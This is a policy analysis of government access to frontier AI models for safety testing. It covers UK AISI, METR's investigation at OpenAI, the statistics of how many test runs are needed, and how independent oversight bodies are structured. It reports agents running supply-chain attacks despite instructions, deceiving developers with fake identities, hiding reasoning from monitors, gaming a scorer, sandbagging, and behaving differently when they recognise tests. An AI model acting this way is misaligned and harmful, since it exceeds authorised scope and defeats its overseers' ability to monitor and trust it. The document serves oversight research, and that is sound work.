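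The agency has no court that can enforce its access. An American inspector dealing with an American AI company would have one. UK AISI, dealing with a company in California, would have more power to enforce access than the agency but less than the American inspector.

### What a British law could reach

Parliament can pass a law about conduct anywhere, but the UK government would struggle to enforce a law about a model held in the United States. British officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas without American permission, and American courts generally decline to collect another country's fines.

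American law may also forbid the access that a British statute requires. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them. A peer told the Lords that month that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off people who were not American citizens. Testers can use a model over the internet without the developer sending its weights abroad, but a restriction on foreign users prevents that too. If a British statute had required access at the time, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American government because that government could prosecute its executives.

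In September, by contrast, the White House reportedly made a request. A company that wants to cooperate with UK AISI can decline a request more easily if it can say that British law requires it to cooperate. So a legal duty might well have kept access open in September, though it would have achieved nothing in June. Its protection would also be weak, since Washington could turn the next request into an order if a company used British law to resist it.

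Britain has more practical leverage within its own territory. It could forbid developers to sell a model there until UK AISI had tested it for a minimum period. Foreign companies would have a reason to comply, to protect their British revenue, though British customers might wait longer for new models. But this rule would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model outside the United States. Such a rule gives testers no leverage over models that a developer keeps for selected partners in its home country, and those may be the models that worry testers most.

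Without a new statute, departments could refuse to buy from a developer that shuts out UK AISI, and hospitals and other public bodies could adopt the same rule. But the threat is weakened by the government's need for the products. Narayan said in his October speech that two government pilots had used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in public systems. A minister who wants that work to continue will hesitate to stop buying the best models.

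A British court could order managers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters to produce records under their control. It would have much less power over a developer with only a sales team in Britain, and any developer could move sensitive work abroad if such orders became frequent. The clause that ministers tabled in October may offer another route, through British operators that use a foreign model.

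At a press conference for the speech, a questioner asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he called them "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the episode that UK AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to research ways to verify what AI systems and agents do. Other national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. All of this work can continue when a developer withholds a model, and it would make the institute more resilient and perhaps a more attractive partner. But ministers would still not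 learn from it what an untested model can do. The £1.6 billion that the government is investing in British AI companies and hardware has the same limitation, because a British model would reveal little about the dangers of an American one.

### Agreements between governments

A written agreement between the British and American governments could remove American barriers to sharing models with UK AISI, which no British statute can do. It could exempt UK AISI's testers from export restrictions, as trusted users under agreed security rules. It could limit the American review to a fixed number of days, after which the developer could share the model with Britain. It could also require the United States to tell Britain when it had asked a company to withhold a model, so that UK AISI would not have to learn this from the press. None of the reports on October's reversal mentions written terms of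 this kind.

An American president could still abandon an agreement like that, but he would have to do so openly and answer to an ally. In September, by contrast, an unnamed official could end British access with a private request to two companies.

Burnham has proposed something much broader. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 his office announced that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

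- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from those who would misuse it.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, he is also opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

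The guardrail on independent experts is the one that bears on access, but it leaves most of the difficult questions open, including who the experts would be, whether a developer could refuse them, and whether experts from one country could test a model held in another. Drug control also started with principles alone, in 1912, and governments did not accept binding estimates until 1931. The Manchester Compact could be a useful first step, but AI developers release new models every few weeks, and nineteen years would be a long time to wait for binding rules.

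It also needs countries that may not want it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain must win the support of the United States and China. In September, when Burnham called for a single set of global principles, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

If Washington stays out, a smaller group of countries could still impose the same testing condition on sales. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with bodies modelled on UK AISI, including France and Japan. Several of them could adopt the condition and accept each other's results, so that a developer would face one test instead of several. A company might postpone its launch in Britain to avoid a test, but it would be far less willing to give up Britain, France and Japan together. The narcotics treaty similarly reaches governments that never joined it,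 through the countries that sell them morphine. The comparison is imperfect because those countries are exporters, while the countries setting terms for AI would be importers, with no leverage over a developer whose government had forbidden it to export.

### An observation that would settle it

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses its AI Office access to a general-purpose model on the European market. Britain has no such power, and UK AISI asks for access to many of the same models by agreement. The next time the White House asks a developer to keep a model from foreign testers, and the developer still sells it in Europe, the AI Office and UK AISI could both ask for the same access, such as a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

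If the AI Office obtained access and UK AISI did not, that would be strong evidence in favour of a legal duty. If both were refused, the obstacle would be the American government, and Britain would do better to put its effort into an agreement with Washington. If both were admitted, voluntary access would have survived the kind of pressure that critics expect to end it. One case would not be conclusive, because the EU's market is much larger than Britain's and a developer might give way because of the market's size rather than the law.

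A longer record would help, and UK AISI could start one on its own. For every major release, it could publish the dates on which it requested and received the model, the version it tested and the date testing ended. None of this would help anyone misuse a model. After two years, Parliament could see how many models the institute had missed and whether developers had withheld more of them after an unwelcome finding. A developer might object to having its refusals listed, but if the institute kept the list private to avoid giving offence, that would be evidence of how much its access depends on staying on good terms with developers.

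## How much access it takes to verify a claim

An institute can test every model a developer hands over without learning whether the developer kept one back, because searching for a hidden model takes a different kind of access from testing a known one. A mandate that promises "access to models" will therefore let the institute check some of a developer's safety claims but not others. The table lists five common claims and the minimum access needed to test each one.

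| Claim | Least access that can test it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Queries to a version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning if the claim is that the model cannot do something | Testers may not find the best way to use the model |
| How strong its safeguards are | Queries to the exact version that customers will get, with every safeguard on | Someone may invent a new attack the following week |
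| How the model tends to behave | Many runs with the model's full written reasoning, plus weights and internal activations if it recognises tests | Real use may differ from every test |
| Whether the developer followed its own safety policy | Training records, logs and private interviews with staff | Staff may never have recorded a decision |
| Whether undisclosed models exist | Site visits to data centres, checked against records of computing use | The developer may have trained the model somewhere else |

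(Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. Activations are the values that a model computes internally as it works.)

Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less access than showing that it is safe. Testers need only one successful attempt to show that a model can break into a company's network, but if they fail a hundred times, they may simply have given up too early.

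### What testers can learn from queries

With the simplest form of access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its replies, as any customer can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than this. Nobody can try every possible request, so an auditor who can only send requests will miss failures that another wording would have triggered. The replies also don't show why a failure happened, so it is hard to tell whether the developer has fixed the cause or only the example in the auditor's report. The paper argues that auditors should also be able to examine a model's weights and activations, fine-tune it, and read the developer's documentation and internal test results.

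Their argument has held up better for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The result still shows a good deal about what the model can do. Testers can get a result like this without looking inside the model, although they did need a version that would not refuse.

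METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had similar access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the company's agent software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The setup guide matters because a model with badly configured tools will look less capable than it is.

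A test of a model's capability can establish only a minimum. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. It also acknowledged that better software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved the Zero Energy results. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and the institute has compared ten methods of detecting it. To check a developer's claim that its model cannot help someone make a weapon, the tester should be able to fine-tune the model, because training it on a few examples of a task done well can bring out a hidden ability.

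Safeguards have to be tested on the version of the model that is on sale, with all of them switched on. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine proposals for licensed private bodies that would check AI systems. They argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a fresh review. By that standard, UK AISI's tests of a prototype safeguard in May can help a developer improve it, but they don't verify anything about the product customers receive in July.

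### How many runs are enough

Testers find it harder to establish how a model tends to behave than what it can do. The AI Security Institute explains that they must determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model may behave well nine times and badly the tenth, so the answer depends heavily on how many times they test it.

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, is a good example. The institute gave OpenAI's models a security task in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of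 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

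If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the testers had run each model only 20 times, the chance of missing the behaviour would have been about 27% for Sol (0.937^20) and about 0.1% for Astra (0.708^20).

The same formula gives the lowest failure rate that a clean result can rule out. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a failure rate above that bound would pass all *n* runs less than 5% of the time.

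| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Chance of missing a 6.3% behaviour | Chance of missing a 29.2% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 6% | 4% | Practically none |
| 100 | 3% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 300 | 1% | Practically none | Practically none |

(The table uses the exact formula. The 3/*n* shortcut gives slightly higher bounds when *n* is small.)

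So the zero for GPT-5.5 would be weak reassurance after 20 runs and fairly strong reassurance after 300. But even 300 may be too few for a popular product. If customers run an agent a million times a day, a failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand will happen about a thousand times a day, and testers would need some 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars for a single scenario.

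Testers also have to be careful about which runs they count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the research. A run in which the model refuses to start doesn't test whether it would sabotage the work, so it should not count towards *n*.

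Repeating one scenario 300 times is also weak evidence about a different scenario. The 122 cyber tests of July 2026 were all runs of a single challenge. The AI Security Institute found unauthorised action in 10 of them, about 8%, but it might have found none in 122 runs of another challenge.

### When a model recognises the test

All of this arithmetic depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. Advanced models can often tell a test from real use. Test environments tend to be tidier than real ones, their tasks often resemble published tests, and an agent that can explore its environment may find direct clues. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent that it had run in a sealed environment with some countermeasures in place. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's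 research.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of its *n* tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining runs are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognises 90% of 300 tests, only 30 runs are informative, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, clean runs give no information about ordinary use, however many there are.

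The testers don't know *r*, either. They can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, and this is one reason to demand the raw version. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. The AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did so without reasoning about it in writing, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. Transformer reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

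Six days after the release, OpenAI wrote in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse, so testers can't assume that models behave their best when watched. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no real person to suffer, so Astra's 29.2% could be too high as well as too low. UK AISI named this awareness as the main limitation of its test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated because they believed a scoring program would grade them.

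Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, concludes that even full access to weights and training logs does not resolve the problem. He is right that such access offers no guarantee, since nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its weights, but it is still useful. An evaluator with the weights can look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, and study how its behaviour changes when those signs are weaker. Logs of ordinary use are probably even more valuable, because they record what the model did outside tests.

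### What a short window rules out

Maynard complained to Narayan about a "compressed testing window." The length of the window determines which tests are possible. A typical GPT-6 Astra run in Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with one week could complete only three such runs. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, at about 15 hours.

Testers can run many copies at once if the developer allows enough traffic, which solves most of the counting problem. But steps that depend on each other have to run in sequence. A tester who notices something odd in the first batch has to read the records, form an explanation, change the test and run it again. Three rounds leave little room for a mistake. A week is also too short to build a new environment on the scale of Zero Energy, and usually too short to fine-tune a model and repeat the full set of tests.

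This biases short tests towards failures that testers already know about, so a developer that gives testers a week will mostly learn whether its new model repeats them. UK AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing a model's behaviour, and its September test looked for attacks similar to those that agents had carried out in the summer. UK AISI also calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

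### METR's six days at OpenAI

Testing can't answer questions about what has already happened. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations examine its records. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

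OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, and the contents of the software cache the agents had turned into a message board. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could also use GPT-5.6 Sol for free to analyse the material, and used roughly $400,000 worth of credits in six days.

METR used these records to establish how the attack developed and, to a fair degree, why. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. As METR understands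 it, the scorer did not make that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Nobody could have discovered this by querying the models afterwards. An outsider who saw only the damage at Hugging Face might reasonably have concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the answers.

METR also used the records to check whether they were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that it had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. By the same sampling arithmetic, a sample of 100 with no gaps would rule out a missing share above about 3%. The method resembles how the narcotics board matches one country's exports with another's imports, except that OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

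METR needed this check because the first set of transcripts was inadequate. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection was bound to over-represent the attackers, so it couldn't show how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of it. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit with 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. If OpenAI had held METR to the two days originally planned, the published account would have been considerably weaker.

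METR could not check several things that a government would want to know:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work;
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, although OpenAI had said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May;
- what the agents did after 13 July, when they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems;
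- how the main model would behave in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It could ask for more data, and often got it, but it relied on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked to test whether they could alter the record. METR found only small and obvious examples, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

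Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that the copies made errors that took some time to catch. Sol was also one of the models that had used the message board. METR reports no sign that this affected the analysis, but an inspector who has a choice should use a model from a different developer.

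A fuller investigation would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, which METR estimated could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access, and for doing so early. But it set the dates, and METR needed its agreement on which questions to investigate. An investigator with a legal right to records could have chosen both the dates and the questions.

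### Checking the company

Checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy mostly means establishing who did what, and when. Suppose a company promises to test every model for biological misuse before release, and shows an auditor a test report dated 3 May for a model released on 5 May. The auditor would need the logs to see whether the tests used the final model or an earlier version, and would need to ask an engineer whether anyone with the authority to stop the release had read the report. Without that access, the auditor can confirm only that a report exists. A phrase quoted by Kalkar and colleagues describes such an audit well: "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them."

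Undisclosed models are harder to find, because an inspector can't ask for the records of a model that nobody has admitted exists. The most developed proposals rely on the enormous amount of computing needed to train a large model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the largest data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports of how they use their chips. An auditor could also send mathematical challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors could then visit the site, check the chips for tampering and compare them with the usage reports.

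Counting chips might well catch a secret attempt to train a new model from scratch. It would be much less likely to catch secret versions of an existing model, because fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing. Data centres also serve customers, and an auditor can't tell a chip doing that from one training a model. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make less sense if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing for it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and a private conversation with an engineer would probably reveal such a model sooner than a count of chips would.

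### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with what Kalkar and colleagues call "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, to build an evaluation practice.

An evaluator who works inside the company could solve several of the problems above. They can start before the final model exists, follow it from one version to the next and read logs of ordinary use. They may also hear about decisions that nobody wrote down. METR's experience suggests that working on site helps, since its researchers kept finding that they needed data they had not known to ask for.

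But employees of a large company can't see everything. The most secret projects are usually open only to a small group, and an embedded evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access could spend a year at the company without learning that such a project existed. An agreement would need to name the systems the evaluator can search, and should require the company to record each request it refuses. Kalkar and colleagues also report early tension over what these evaluators may publish, and doubts about whether they will have enough time and information to do the work properly.

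The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers outside auditors as well as internal controls, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so an auditor can examine only what the company agrees to show. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to have independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028, and a bill before Congress would require assessments every six months. California adopted a system for recognising qualified evaluators in September, but does not require developers to use one.

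A yearly audit suits claims about a company's procedures, which change slowly. It is a poor way to check models, because a developer may release several between audits and each may have different safeguards. These laws will therefore work better alongside UK AISI's testing than as a replacement for it. The auditor could check whether a company tests every model before release and acts on the results, and the institute could test whether a particular model is as safe as the company claims.

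Auditors also need a way to deal with missing evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Michigan state auditor who tried to examine an algorithm that the unemployment agency had bought from an outside firm. The agency depended on the firm for the data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down in advance what evidence they need and why, that an oversight body check that each request is proportionate, and that an arbitrator settle any dispute.

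An arbitrator would probably be too slow for a model due out in two weeks. The same paper's simpler proposal, to treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, would help immediately. At present, a developer that withholds evidence may end up with a shorter report and no visible failures. If the evaluator had to list every claim it could not test, the report would at least show the effect of withholding evidence.

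### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about this much access. A stolen set of weights could be worth billions, and a description of a training method could help a rival. Testers can also lose control of an agent, as UK AISI did in July. It has since changed its test security and says some of that work remains.

The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement and a controlled place to work. Kalkar and colleagues point to European rules on large online platforms, which require researchers to show that the data they want is necessary and proportionate. The platform may offer other data instead. Researchers may also have to work in a "data vault", where they can analyse the data but not freely copy it. METR worked under a broadly similar arrangement on OpenAI's premises.

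Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In one general approach, the evaluator sends a test to a sealed computer that holds the model and releases only the agreed results. This hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them. Belfield's challenges to random chips follow the same principle, since the auditor learns only whether a chip is busy.

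These methods work best when the evaluator knows exactly what to ask. A sealed computer can count how many of 300 runs ended in an attack. But METR could not have learned this way that the agents were trying to understand their scorer, because nobody would have thought to include that among the permitted results. Someone had to read the transcripts to find it. Sealed tests might therefore be enough for routine checks of capability and safeguards, but an investigation after an incident needs people who can read whatever they find.

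A body can also protect secrets when it publishes instead of when it investigates. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Kalkar and colleagues would go further. The company and the oversight body would get the full findings, anyone settling a dispute would get the relevant parts, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what the limits were.

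Trade secrets are a good reason to control who sees the evidence and where they see it. They are a much weaker reason to withhold it from the evaluator, and hardly a reason at all to hide which version of a model the evaluator tested or how many times it ran the test. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether a test with no failures rules out failure rates above 1% or only those above 14%.

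## What keeps findings independent of those who receive them

An expert body must be independent of both the government that receives its findings and whoever it monitors. A minister might want UK AISI to soften a finding about a model because he hopes its developer will build a data centre in Britain. The developer might want the same because it has a model to sell. A fixed term would protect the institute's director from the minister, but it would not remove the incentive to please a developer the director hopes to work for next year.

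For the narcotics board the two problems merge, because the governments that elect its members are also the ones it checks. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a British committee of experts, has mostly the first problem, because it monitors nobody. It advises ministers on how harmful particular drugs are, and they must consult it before they change a drug's legal class. In 2009 a minister sacked its chairman for what he said in public, and the government then had to write rules about what advisers may say.

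| | INCB | UK AISI | CAISI | Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | UN Economic and Social Council, by secret ballot | The government | Commerce Department, with the White House able to intervene | Home Secretary |
| Who can dismiss | The same Council, but only if nine Board members recommend it | The government | The administration | Home Secretary |
| Length of term | Five years, renewable | None in law | None in law | Usually three years, renewable |
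| Outside posts | None that could impair impartiality | Civil service rules; the vice-chair also advises the AI Taskforce | Federal conflict-of-interest rules | Members keep their jobs and declare their interests |
| Who pays | The UN | The government | Congress, year by year, plus a federal loan | Home Office |
| Who employs the staff | The UN | The government | The Commerce Department | Home Office |
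| Who decides on publication | The Board | The institute in practice, without a legal right | The administration | The council in practice |

On paper the Board is much the best protected of the four.

### Who chooses the members

A secret ballot makes it hard for a large country to check whether a small one voted as asked. It has less effect on who the candidates are, because governments nominate most of them.

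The World Health Organization must nominate at least five people for its three seats, so even here the Council has a choice. Krishnamoorthy gives a technical reason for these seats: a board that sets estimates of medical need should include people who know medicine. The seats probably help independence too, because a health organisation has less reason than a government to nominate someone who will defend that government's drug laws. They are not token seats, since two of the organisation's three nominees in 2006, Hamid Ghodse and Philip Emafo, had between them held the Board's presidency every year from 2000 to 2004, according to the membership list in Bewley-Taylor and Trace.

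The 1961 treaty created a Board of eleven, though some delegates had wanted thirteen so that more of the newly independent states could take part. The 1972 amendments added two seats, both for the governments' list, which cut the health organisation's guaranteed share from 27% to 23%. The 1961 drafters had also shortened the 1925 convention's requirement of "technical competence" to "competence", so that the Council could elect an eminent person who was not an expert. These changes made the Board more representative, which is a reasonable aim but sometimes competes with independence.

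### Outside posts

Under the 1925 convention, a member could not hold an office that put him in "direct dependence" on his government. At first this excluded every serving official. People who were free of their governments and could travel to three meetings a year without pay were hard to find, and in some countries the state employed nearly everyone with the right knowledge. The Economic and Social Council therefore relaxed the rule in the late 1940s. An official could join if he gave up his post while a member and took no instructions, and a professor at a state-funded university could keep his job.

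The 1961 treaty replaced this with a ban on any position or activity "liable to impair their impartiality". Krishnamoorthy thought the new wording might even admit a serving government employee, if the Council decided that his particular job did not affect his judgement. He called this a considerable departure from existing practice.

His reading was shrewd. The Board's members in 2006 included the director of a Russian state research centre, who was also listed as a chief expert at the Russian health ministry, and the chairman of the Australian National Council on Drugs, which advised the Australian government. The relaxed 1925 rule might have allowed the research post, but it seems less likely to have allowed the ministry one. These appointments show how much the newer rule leaves to the people who apply it, though they don't show that either member was biased.

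The 1961 rule is wider in another way, because it covers a seat on a drug company's board or a job with a campaign group, neither of which makes anyone dependent on a government. A drafter can use both kinds of rule. A mandate for an AI institute could flatly forbid its senior staff to work for a developer, own its shares or negotiate for a job there, and add a general clause to cover cases the drafters didn't foresee. The flat ban is easy to check because it depends on facts such as whether someone owns shares.

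### Terms and dismissal

Board members served five years under the 1925 convention. The 1961 treaty cut this to three to give more states a turn, and the 1972 amendments restored five. A five-year term outlasts many governments, but members can stand again. Ghodse, for example, had been on the Board for fourteen years by 2006. A member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the states that vote. A single long term would remove that incentive, but the Board would lose good members when they know the work best.

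The treaty's rule on dismissal is stronger. Under Article 10, the Council may remove a member only if the member no longer meets the conditions on competence, impartiality and outside posts, and nine of the thirteen Board members recommend removal. A government that wanted to remove a member over a finding would first have to persuade the member's colleagues.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, had no protection against dismissal as chair of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In January 2009, the government moved cannabis into a more serious legal class against the council's advice. In a lecture that July, Nutt criticised the decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than several illegal drugs, including ecstasy and LSD. When a research centre published the lecture in October, Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, told him to resign. Five other council members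 resigned within a fortnight.

Johnson argued that nobody can both advise a government and campaign against its policy. His argument has some merit, since the public may mistake a chairman's opinion for the council's. But on cannabis, Nutt was repeating what the council had published. If a chairman may not defend the council's advice after a minister rejects it, the council has a public voice only when the minister agrees with it.

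The government responded in March 2010 with its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under these principles, advisers should be free from political interference, may publish their research, and may talk to the press if they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they reject advice. Under the Ministerial Code, which sets out how ministers should behave, they should now have regard to the principles.

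The principles would have made Nutt's dismissal more embarrassing, but they would probably not have prevented it. Under those principles, neither side should undermine "mutual trust", which is roughly what Johnson accused Nutt of doing. The Home Secretary still appoints and dismisses the members. In 2011 Parliament even removed the requirement that the council include members of certain professions, such as medicine and chemistry.

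Ministers have since rejected the council's advice without sacking the chairman, for instance when they decided in 2013 to ban khat, a stimulant leaf. But ministers can also exert control through appointments instead of dismissals. In 2019 Alex Stevens, a criminologist, resigned from the council over what he called political vetting, after a minister turned down an applicant who had criticised the government's drug policy on social media. Rejecting an applicant often goes unnoticed, unlike sacking a chairman, so a mandate that protects only existing members gives rather little protection. An independent panel could draw up a shortlist, as the World Health Organization does for the Board, and the minister could be required to choose from it.

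### CAISI in 2026

CAISI shows what can happen to a body with none of these protections. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Commerce Department instead says that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

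MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. An administration could reasonably worry about a director who had just left a company he would be testing. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the reports mention no objection to that. A rule on conflicts of interest would have applied to both companies. Some officials believed the decision was due to Anthropic's dispute with the administration at the time.

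In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order on frontier models. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. Congress did not start asking about the halt in publication until August.

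Fall resigned in July after about three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson saying that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting director of CAISI. Raman was already overseeing CAISI, and he also runs the rest of NIST.

According to an October report, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA, citing The Information, adds that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. The invitation would then have come around the time of Burns's removal and before the order to stop publishing.

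Much of this was brought together in an Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke, published on 8 November and carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026). Its account of the new reporting line relies on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so the claim lacks official confirmation. It does fit the October report, which cited a White House official.

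Cairncross lost his job soon after CAISI's staff were told to answer to him. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that President Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director* reports that the post went temporarily to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

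The administration has given plausible reasons for some of these decisions. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. Models that can break into computer networks are also a matter of national security, and a careless report could help an attacker.

The reason for stopping publication has since weakened, though. Officials asked for the halt while they implemented the executive order, and the White House finished the order's testing framework at the start of August. Three months later, CAISI was still publishing nothing. Some officials thought at the time that the halt was less about security than about a dispute over who would control model testing, since the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

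Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy, and that this sidelines the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether officials have altered a finding. Critics quoted in the report fear that officials will do so, but nobody has produced an example.

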